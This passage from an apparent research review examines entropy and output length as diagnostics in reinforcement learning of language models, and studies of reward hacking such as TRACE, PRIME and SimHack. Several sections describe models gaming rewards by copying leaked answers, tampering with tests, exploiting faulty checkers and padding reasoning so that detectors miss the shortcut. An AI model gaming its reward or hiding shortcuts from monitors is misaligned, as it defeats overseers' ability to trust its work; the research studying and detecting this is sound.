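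In a direct test on Sokoban, the researchers ranked the prompts in each batch by reward variance and trained four models, each on a different quarter of the ranking.

| Prompts used | Task success | Estimated dependence on input | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

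The models trained on the highest and lowest quarters ended with similar entropy, so entropy would have barely distinguished them, even though one solved almost twice as many puzzles as the other.

*RAGEN-2* therefore filters prompts before each update, keeping those with the highest reward variance until they account for 90% of the total variance. With PPO, this raised peak success from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake. It made almost no difference on the two mathematical tasks, where success was already above 90%. The advantage on FrozenLake also disappeared when at least 80% of moves were random, because most of the reward variance then came from luck.

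These experiments show that reward variance matters for learning, but they are weaker evidence that the regularising terms erase the reasoning's dependence on the input. An entropy bonus could plausibly do this, because it favours spreading probability whatever the input. But a KL penalty should help to preserve that dependence, because it pulls the policy towards the reference model, whose reasoning does depend on the input. In the paper's main analysis, adjusting the KL penalty or entropy bonus rarely improved dependence on the input, but according to an appendix, both kept it stable while it fell in the baseline run. Removing both terms from an otherwise identical run would be a more direct test.

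### Whether template collapse is gaming

Template collapse is usually not gaming. In these tasks the reward follows success fairly closely, and the agents that collapsed did not earn more of it, so they were not over-optimised either. An agent may write boilerplate and still act correctly, because its choice of action can depend directly on the observation.

Reasoning that no longer depends on the input would count as gaming if the reward were also meant to measure the quality of the reasoning, for example through a judge that accepted plausible boilerplate. Answers can also stop depending on the input. Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote model gamed its reward by giving nearly every prompt the same answer, even though its token entropy was high.

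### Loopholes that need little reasoning

A different failure occurs when the final answer earns the reward but the written reasoning did little to produce it. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) assume that a policy exploits a loophole when doing so is easier than solving the problem. Their method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), measures how much of the reasoning a model needs before it can earn the reward.

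The researchers trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models on mathematics and programming problems with one of two loopholes. In some runs the prompt gave away the answer, and in others the checker also accepted wrong outputs that had an irrelevant feature. For comparison, they trained models on the same kind of task without a loophole. To detect whether a model was exploiting the loophole, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed, or rescored the output with a reliable checker.

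TRACE cuts a model's reasoning off at several points, forces it to answer immediately and records the average proxy reward at each point. If $\bar r(f)$ is the average reward after a fraction $f$ of the reasoning, the score is the area under the curve,

$$\int_0^1 \bar r(f)\,df.$$

Suppose two models each write 300 tokens of reasoning. One can answer correctly only after 240 tokens, so its score is 0.2. The other can earn the reward after 30, so its score is 0.9, even though its visible reasoning is just as long. A response counts as gaming if its score is above the model's average before reinforcement learning.

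The researchers compared TRACE with language models that read the full reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged responses that are gaming with the share of gaming responses that get flagged. In one test with Qwen2.5-3B, TRACE reached nearly 1.0 on mathematics, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning levelled off at about 0.7. On programming, TRACE reached about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter model stayed below 0.1. When only a quarter or half of the mathematics training data contained a loophole, TRACE's score still rose above 0.8 once gaming began.

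In the mathematics runs with leaked answers, Wang, Joshi and colleagues also plotted output length and divergence from the starting model. The TRACE score rose sharply when the model began to exploit the leak and stayed flat in the model trained without the leak. Length and divergence changed in similar ways in both models, so neither measure would have shown which model was exploiting the leak.

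### Why visible length can stay normal

The checker in these experiments scores only the final output, so shortening the explanation doesn't increase the reward. A KL penalty also encourages the policy to keep the reference model's relative probabilities for outputs with equal reward. If the reference model normally writes a few hundred tokens of explanation before answering, a policy that copies a leaked answer will tend to write them too, even when it no longer needs them to find the answer. In one example, the model reasoned its way to a wrong result and then switched to the leaked answer at the end, as if correcting itself.

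Length can still change if a policy finds a shorter way to earn the reward. One coding model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped writing reasoning when it exploited a faulty checker. TRACE could not score this model because there was no reasoning to cut off, but anyone who read its output would have found it unusual.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues also tested harder loopholes by hiding the leaked answers behind one to three steps of calculation. Models took longer to learn these exploits but still ended with almost full reward. The 72-billion-parameter reader detected them well because the calculation appeared in the text, but it did poorly when the prompt stated the answer directly. TRACE is therefore most useful for simple loopholes, which leave little evidence in the reasoning.

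A high TRACE score does not prove gaming, because the score can also rise when a model has become good at a task, settles on the right answer early and continues writing. The researchers suggest correcting for this by testing the trained model on problems known to have no loophole. They also expect that penalising high scores during training would teach a policy to keep the shortcut out of its reasoning until the end.

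They then used the scores to look for unknown loopholes. They sorted responses into two clusters by score and asked a language model to compare the clusters. The model correctly identified the leaked answers, but they had already told it in the instructions that gaming cases typically had hints at the start of the prompt. The experiment therefore shows that TRACE separated the two groups well, but not that the procedure would find a loophole without such help.

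A related method, from *Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), needs no reward and measures how early a model's forced answers match its own eventual answer. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-3B 50 grade-school mathematics problems, each with and without the correct answer as a hint. In the median response, the model was committed to its answer after 3% of the reasoning with the hint and 73% without it. The experiment involved no training, and the hint stayed in the prompt when the researchers forced early answers. The result shows that the method can detect an answer that is available in advance, which is easier than detecting an exploit learned in training.

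### Signs that come before gaming

TRACE detects gaming that has already begun. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for earlier changes. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on 3,200 programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests with known loopholes as the proxy reward and a complete set as the true score. The run showed both over-optimisation and gaming. The proxy pass rate climbed to 86%, but the true pass rate peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the share of gaming solutions approached 65%.

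The researchers call the capability they studied PRIME, after the paper's title. It has three parts: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the faulty tests will accept it, and explaining how a wrong solution could pass. At each checkpoint, they showed the policy the same set of wrong solutions that passed the tests and asked it to do all three. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of solutions for which all three grades were at least 4.

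The three abilities appeared in order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained gaming, defined as a rate of at least 25% at two checkpoints in a row, began at about step 164. The combined score passed 0.35 about 40 steps earlier, but the researchers chose this threshold to describe the curve and did not fix it in advance.

Both the score and the gaming rate rise during training, so a lead of 40 steps could simply reflect the passage of time. Beigi and colleagues therefore grouped 200 checkpoints from before the onset by their current gaming rate. Among those with a rate below 5%, the rate 20 steps later averaged 5% if the PRIME score was low, 18% if it was intermediate and 37% if it was high. Among those with a rate of 15% to 30%, the averages were 25%, 48% and 63%. Checkpoints with little gaming but a high score were thus followed by more gaming, on average, than checkpoints with a higher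 gaming rate but a low score.

The PRIME score measures what the policy can do, even if the policy rarely does it. When the researchers switched a gaming model to the complete tests, its gaming rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its score stayed at about 0.73. When the faulty tests returned, sustained gaming resumed after 22 steps. The score is also hard to compare across models. In one comparison, an instruction-tuned Llama model had the highest score, 0.82, and gamed in 48% of its solutions, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.78 but gamed in 65%.

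### How a rare exploit becomes common

Gaming can grow from a very low starting rate. In *Steering RL Training*, a forum post that compares ways to prevent gaming, Qwen3-4B tried to interfere with its tests in 0.09% of answers before training. After 200 steps of GRPO with an exploitable checker, it gamed in about 79% of evaluation answers, and in another 14% it solved the problem but still tried to interfere with the tests. The same training without the loophole left the gaming rate at about zero.

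Even such a rare behaviour can spread. Each step in these runs used 256 rollouts, so at a rate of 0.09%, the chance that at least one rollout in a step contains the exploit is about 21%. With 1,024 rollouts per step, the chance is 60%. If the exploit earns the reward while the other 15 rollouts for that prompt fail, GRPO gives it an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied how this growth depends on the training recipe. They recorded 325 GRPO runs on programming problems with two kinds of loophole, using Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half the rollouts were gaming. A higher gaming rate before training did not always mean an earlier onset. With the same starting model, onset depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts, and varied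 between repeated runs of one recipe.

Deng and colleagues' simulator, SimHack, tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a gaming answer and anything else for each training problem. At every simulated step it samples outcomes, then updates the probabilities for all problems, so gaming on one problem can make gaming on another more likely. They fitted these effects to ten runs of the smaller model and predicted the onset for eight recipes on the larger one.

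The predicted median onset differed from the observed one by 11.3% on average. Estimating the median from five real runs of each recipe gave a larger average error, 23.5%, because the onset varied widely between runs. Both methods had zero error on one of the eight recipes, probably because its runs never reached the threshold and the researchers recorded the final step as the onset. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

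The onset tended to come earlier with more rollouts per problem, which fits the calculation above. It also tended to come earlier when training started with easy problems, possibly because correct answers then become rare later in training, leaving the exploit with less competition. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four problem orders that should delay gaming. In real training, the onset came on average 97% later with these than with four standard orders. The method needs labelled examples of gaming from earlier runs on the same problems, so it can forecast the spread of a known exploit but not the discovery of a new one.

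### The missing curves

None of these papers plots entropy, length and the gaming rate for the same run. Wang, Gui and colleagues recorded entropy and length, but the failure they studied is mostly not gaming. Wang, Joshi and colleagues plotted length, but not entropy, for models with and without a loophole. The papers by Beigi and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues include detailed curves of the gaming rate, but not of entropy or length.

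There is therefore good evidence that gaming can develop without a distinctive change in length, and the majority-vote run shows that it can occur with high token entropy. None of these papers reports a gaming run in which both length and entropy stayed normal, or tests the covariance formula's prediction that entropy rises and then falls as a rare exploit spreads.

The SimHack data could fill part of this gap. Deng and colleagues stored the text and a gaming label for more than 19 million rollouts and plan to release them. Researchers could then measure the length and variety of answers to each problem before, during and after gaming begins. Calculating token entropy would also require the models' probabilities. The runs would provide only a limited test of length growth, because they capped answers at 1,536 tokens and turned off the models' separate thinking mode.

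## Using the two signals as alarms and as training targets

Entropy and length are attractive as alarms because, unlike PRIME and SimHack, they need no graded or labelled examples. But a useful alarm has to go off before the damage occurs, and not in most healthy runs. Some developers also train on the two signals, by rewarding entropy or penalising length, which changes what the signals mean.

### Warnings on the training dashboard

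Verma makes the strongest case for alarms, reporting that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. The most predictive signal is entropy per token, and a steady fall from about 0.4 towards 0.05 means collapse is near. Verma also recommends monitoring the average and spread of rewards, the divergence from the reference model, the size of the gradient and the share of badly formatted outputs. Verma suggests intervening when entropy has been below 0.10 for about ten steps or when the divergence exceeds about 0.5, but describes these limits as starting points.

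Entropy will probably change before reward does. Learning stops once the rollouts for each prompt are alike, but the policy can still give the answers it has already learned, so its average reward may hold steady for a while.

The handbook does not say how many runs the figure of 30 to 100 steps' warning is based on, and some of its cases do not fit. In the first of six runs with a 14-billion-parameter coding agent, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and outputs shrank to about four tokens. According to one table, the fifth run collapsed between steps 18 and 22, which is too early for 30 steps' warning, but the chapter on that kind of failure describes about 80 stable steps before the collapse.

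Even if most failed runs set off an alarm, an alarm does not necessarily mean that a run will fail. Suppose 20 of 100 runs fail and the alarm goes off in 18 of those 20. If it also goes off in half of the 80 healthy runs, only 31% of alarms are correct. If it goes off in 5% of the healthy runs, 82% are correct. Cui and colleagues saw entropy fall in all 11 of their base models while test accuracy rose, so an alarm based on falling entropy alone could easily go off in many healthy runs.

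### Five runs of a search agent

Verma's main example is a series of runs that trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns.

| Version | Entropy control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | None | Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps |
| v2 | Large entropy bonus | Entropy exploded and the text became incoherent |
| v3 | Smaller entropy bonus | Entropy did not settle |
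| v4 | Clip-Higher | Entropy still collapsed, but later |
| v5 | Clip-Cov | Entropy fluctuated, then declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64 |

In v1, the rollouts for each question became more alike and learning stalled, but nothing crashed. An entropy alarm would have been useful, because a developer who watched only the reward might have kept paying for a run that had stopped improving.

The evidence is thin, however. The table has one run per setting, and the whole project used two machines with eight GPUs each. The published entropy plot uses logged values only for the ends of each run and the peak of v2, and the curves between them are interpolated, so it cannot show how long before the stall a warning would have come. The handbook is also inconsistent about the smaller bonus, since one chapter reports that the collapse returned while an appendix table records a slower explosion.

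Clip-Cov may not be the only reason v5 succeeded, because that version also had a new reward. When Verma kept the new reward and removed Clip-Cov, the run did not collapse, though its accuracy swung erratically.

### Failures in which the reward keeps rising

An alarm that predicts a fall in reward may not detect gaming, because a policy that games its reward can keep earning more of it. For example, one of Verma's search agents gained points for a correct answer and for using retrieved evidence, and lost points for excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. It could earn the evidence points or avoid the penalties even when its answer was wrong.

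In Verma's run, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions correctly at step 500. By step 1,000 its training reward had risen to about 0.50, but its held-out accuracy had dropped to 19.9%. Around step 1,302, its outputs grew so long that the length limit cut them off, and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. Length growth was a sign of trouble in this run, but it came at least 300 steps after accuracy had fallen.

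The remedy was to multiply the points for behaviour by a function of correctness that is zero for a completely wrong answer. According to Verma, this stopped the gaming. The method works only if the agent is sometimes at least partly right, since otherwise the points for behaviour never count.

For an agent, the number of turns is another measure of length. In four other search runs, the number of turns per question rose sharply about 15 training steps before the reward fell, and Verma suggests an alarm at 1.5 times the normal number. But a successful agent can also exceed that threshold. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to research questions that involve both images and text. Its average number of tool calls rose from 14.3 in the first five training steps to 21.7 in the last five, a factor of 1.52, while its validation score improved. The researchers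 expected the increase because they had raised the maximum from 25 turns to 75 during training.

### Rules that need a second measurement

An entropy limit alone would have stopped one of Verma's best runs, which trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. Validation accuracy was still climbing at an entropy of 0.05 to 0.08, below the suggested limit of 0.10. Verma first called such low entropy wasteful but later withdrew that judgement, and now advises reading entropy together with held-out accuracy, pass@k and the spread of scores. Steady entropy does not guarantee progress either, since the sixth coding run remained stable until step 146 but was not learning.

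DAPO applies the same principle to length, using it together with validation accuracy to judge whether a run is deteriorating. In the mathematics runs, early length growth often came with rising accuracy, but later growth under GRPO brought little further gain.

*Long-MDR* turns a combined check into an automatic rule. Let $\bar H_u$ be the average entropy over a recent window of $w$ updates, and let $\bar a_u$ be the average score that a judge model gave the agent's final answers. The rule detects a collapse when

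$$\bar H_{u-w}-\bar H_u\ge\delta_H \quad\text{and}\quad |\bar a_u-\bar a_{u-w}|\le\delta_a$$

for several checks in a row. In words, entropy has fallen by at least $\delta_H$ while the score has barely changed. The rule uses the judge's score without the bonuses and penalties in the training reward, so a change in those cannot hide a plateau.

When the rule detected a collapse, Tai and colleagues returned to the model and optimiser state saved at step 20. They raised the entropy bonus to 0.005, lowered the learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.0000015 and resumed training. Entropy eventually recovered, and the policy diverged from the reference model more slowly than in the original run. By step 25 its validation score was also higher, at 42.3% on a multimodal browsing benchmark with up to 75 tool turns. (With a limit of 50 turns, the final model scored 35.7%.)

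This compares only one resumed run with one original run, and the researchers changed two settings at once. A lower learning rate alone could slow both the divergence and the loss of entropy. Resuming from step 20 with only one of the changes would help separate their effects. Early intervention is still clearly worthwhile in such runs. Collecting rollouts took an average of 25.3 minutes per step after the fifth step, so five unproductive steps would waste more than two hours.

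The *Long-MDR* rule is meant to detect lost exploration and would miss many cases of gaming, because it requires a flat score and a policy that exploits flaws in the judge will usually have a rising one. It can also give a false alarm when a policy has learned all it can from its training problems, because entropy may keep falling after the score levels off. Detecting gaming requires a true score, such as held-out accuracy under a reliable checker.

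The second measurement also has to be precise enough. With 36 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so an alarm based on such a small test could not detect a five-point decline. With 500 questions, the margin is 4.4 points, or about 6 points for the difference between two independent evaluations. Verma learned the need for precision from v5 of the search agent, which scored 66.7% on about 36 TriviaQA questions but 55.6% and 44.0% in two later evaluations with 500 questions.

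### Entropy as a forecast before training begins

Entropy might also help developers choose which version of a model to train. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tested this on programming problems. They saved Qwen2.5-Coder-3B after five different amounts of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate worked solutions. They then gave each version the same 400 steps of GRPO, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. They measured entropy as the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer.

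| SFT epochs | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | Pass@1 before GRPO | Highest pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 after GRPO, larger sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

Developers often choose the version with the highest pass@1, which here would have been the worst starting point for GRPO. Across the 15 runs, each run's highest pass@10 had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with its starting entropy and −0.75 with its starting pass@1.

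Entropy was therefore a useful predictor, but not clearly better than information the developers already had. The amount of SFT predicts the exact order of the five averages for highest pass@10, but entropy does not. Entropy, accuracy and the amount of SFT also changed together, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of entropy.

The size of the effect depends on the evaluation. Peak pass@10 during GRPO differs by 32.5 points between the least and most fine-tuned versions. In the evaluation after training, which used 128 answers per problem instead of 20, the gap is 4.4 points and the version with 1.9 epochs does best. Aphale and Liu propose treating any version with an entropy below 0.18 nats as high-risk. On the seed they used to set this limit, it flags the version with 1.9 epochs but misses the one with 3.8, which had the second-lowest peak pass@10. On the averages in the table,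 it flags every version except the first.

The second alarm goes off if entropy falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150 of GRPO. It flagged the versions with 2.9 and 5.8 epochs, where entropy fell by 56% and 64%, but again missed the one with 3.8, where it fell by 28%. Stopping at step 150 instead of 400 saves 62.5% of the training steps. But for the version with 5.8 epochs, the alarm would have come 100 steps after pass@10 peaked in the same seed, at step 50. By step 200, pass@10 was down to 17.6%.

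In a larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, starting entropy made little difference to pass@10. Starting entropy ranged from 0.185 to 0.399 nats across four versions, but each version's highest pass@10 was between 86.1% and 89.1%. The version with the lowest entropy reached 88.8%.

Aphale and Liu explain the difference by how often all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward. With a success rate of $p$ and eight rollouts, this happens with probability

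$$(1-p)^8+p^8.$$

A group is more likely than not to give no signal when the success rate $p$ is below 8.3%. The DeepSeek versions started with success rates of 35% to 41%, so nearly all their groups gave a signal at first. The Qwen version with the most SFT started at 18.7% but fell to 2.0% by step 200, when about 85% of groups would have given no signal.

That explains why the Qwen model struggled to recover, but not why its success rate fell, because a group without a signal does not push the policy in any direction. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover optimiser momentum and weight decay did further damage. If uninformative groups are the main concern, developers can also count them directly during training.

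### Why entropy bonuses can overshoot

The explosion in Verma's v2 follows naturally from rewarding entropy, because a policy can earn the bonus by writing nonsense. Suppose that training maximises $\mathbb{E}[r]+\lambda H$, where $H$ is the entropy over whole outputs and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy then gives each output a probability proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. If an exact checker accepts $N_c$ outputs and rejects $N_w$, the accuracy of that policy is

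$$\frac{N_c\,e^{1/\lambda}}{N_c\,e^{1/\lambda}+N_w}.$$

Each correct output is much more probable than each wrong one, but there are far more wrong outputs. If the number of wrong outputs, $N_w$, is $10^{100}$ times the number of correct ones, $N_c$, the best policy is almost always correct at $\lambda=0.004$ and almost never correct at $\lambda=0.005$. The switch comes at $\lambda=1/\log(N_w/N_c)$, which is about 0.0043 here.

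The calculation shows how a small increase in the bonus can make incoherent text score higher than correct answers. Real training usually stops far from this optimum, however, and the ratio of wrong to correct outputs varies by prompt.

Cui and colleagues kept entropy stable with one constant bonus. Verma therefore goes too far in concluding that, because the pressure towards collapse changes during training, no constant bonus can hold entropy at a healthy level. Jin and colleagues' adaptive bonus also kept entropy from becoming too low or too high. Tai and colleagues add the stronger bonus only after a collapse because early training already involves plenty of exploration, and extra randomness might keep the policy from building on its first successes.

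### What length penalties preserve and damage

A length penalty does not reward short wrong answers if it applies only to correct ones:

$$R=\text{correct}\times\left[1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell-\mu}{s}\right)\right].$$

"Correct" is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the length of the answer, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of length among the correct rollouts for the same prompt. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ rises from 0 to 1 as $z$ increases. With $\alpha=0.4$, correct answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens receive rewards of 0.89 and 0.71, and a wrong answer receives 0 at any length.

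The pressure towards brevity stays just as strong when answers become similar in length, because the formula divides by the spread. Correct answers of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens also earn 0.89 and 0.71. GR3 compares each length with the average instead, so such a small difference would hardly affect the reward.

Training Qwen3-4B on mathematics with this penalty shortened its answers without an obvious loss of accuracy on AIME 2025. However, the accuracy estimate comes from one attempt at each of 30 problems, so its standard error is about nine percentage points.

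Training reduced accuracy on a task outside mathematics, in which the model had to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained exactly one. Before training, the model usually went through the text word by word and was right in 94% of attempts. After 100 steps with $\alpha=0.4$, it was right in 84%. In half of the failures, it had checked whole paragraphs at a time and found no mistake. It returned to the word-by-word method when asked to work step by step, so it had kept the ability but used it less readily.

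The trained model's reasoning was shorter, but on multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, it more often acknowledged that the hint had decided its answer. Part of this increase remained among answers of the same length, so the shift towards short answers does not fully explain it. Counting every mention of the hint can give the opposite result, because a model may mention the hint and then claim to reason independently.

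These effects differ from the loss of factual accuracy in Lamparth and colleagues' chat model. Their penalty applied to every reply and their reward came from a learned model, so a short wrong reply could receive a higher reward than a longer wrong one. Restricting the penalty to correct answers removes the incentive to shorten wrong ones, but it can still favour shortcuts that usually work.

### When a penalty hides the symptom

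Goodhart's law applies to diagnostics as well as rewards. Suppose that 20% of runs involve gaming, and that answers grow longer in 80% of those runs and in 20% of the others. Length growth then raises the probability of gaming to 50%, and its absence lowers it to about 6%. If developers add a length penalty, answers might grow in only 5% of runs of either kind. Provided the penalty has not changed how often gaming occurs, a flat length curve now leaves the probability at 20%, so it is no longer evidence against gaming, even though the curve looks more reassuring than before.

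A penalty can also fix the underlying fault. If a policy can exploit the reward model only by padding its answers, a length penalty that cancels the reward gained from padding stops the exploitation. But if the policy gets its reward by copying a leaked answer, a length penalty may only shorten the explanation around it. Developers can tell which happened by measuring the true score before and after adding the penalty.

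Aphale and Liu give an example of entropy losing its value in this way. They tried to rescue the 5.8-epoch Qwen version by repeating its SFT with label smoothing, which trains a model to give some probability to every token in the vocabulary. This raises entropy whether or not the extra probability goes to useful tokens. The smoothed model had a pass@1 of 60.0% before GRPO, the highest in the study, but its pass@10 during GRPO peaked at 21.4%, the lowest peak in the study.

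Pass@10 cannot be lower than pass@1 for the same model under the same evaluation, so either the model deteriorated before the first check at step 50 or the two evaluations differed. The test also used only one seed. Even so, the higher entropy did not make the model easier to train.

The reward in *Long-MDR* includes several diagnostics as penalties. For example, an agent loses 0.10 if a new search query matches an earlier one exactly or shares most of its words. It could avoid this penalty by rewording the query and still retrieve the same pages. Tai and colleagues do not report that this happened, but once the reward depends on the number of repeated searches, a low number is weaker evidence of real exploration.

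Measurements inside the network also need testing against a true score, even though ordinary training does not reward them directly. Verma trained all the parameters of Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems, and the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, with thinking mode on, fell from 45.8% to 22.2%. An internal measure of how far its attention patterns had moved from the starting model's was about 0.00022. In a second run, which trained only a small set of added parameters, the measure was about half as large and accuracy held at 46.7%. A third run trained all the parameters but generated its rollouts at lower numerical precision. Its attention patterns moved almost exactly as far as in the first run, but its accuracy was 35.0%, averaged over only two seeds.
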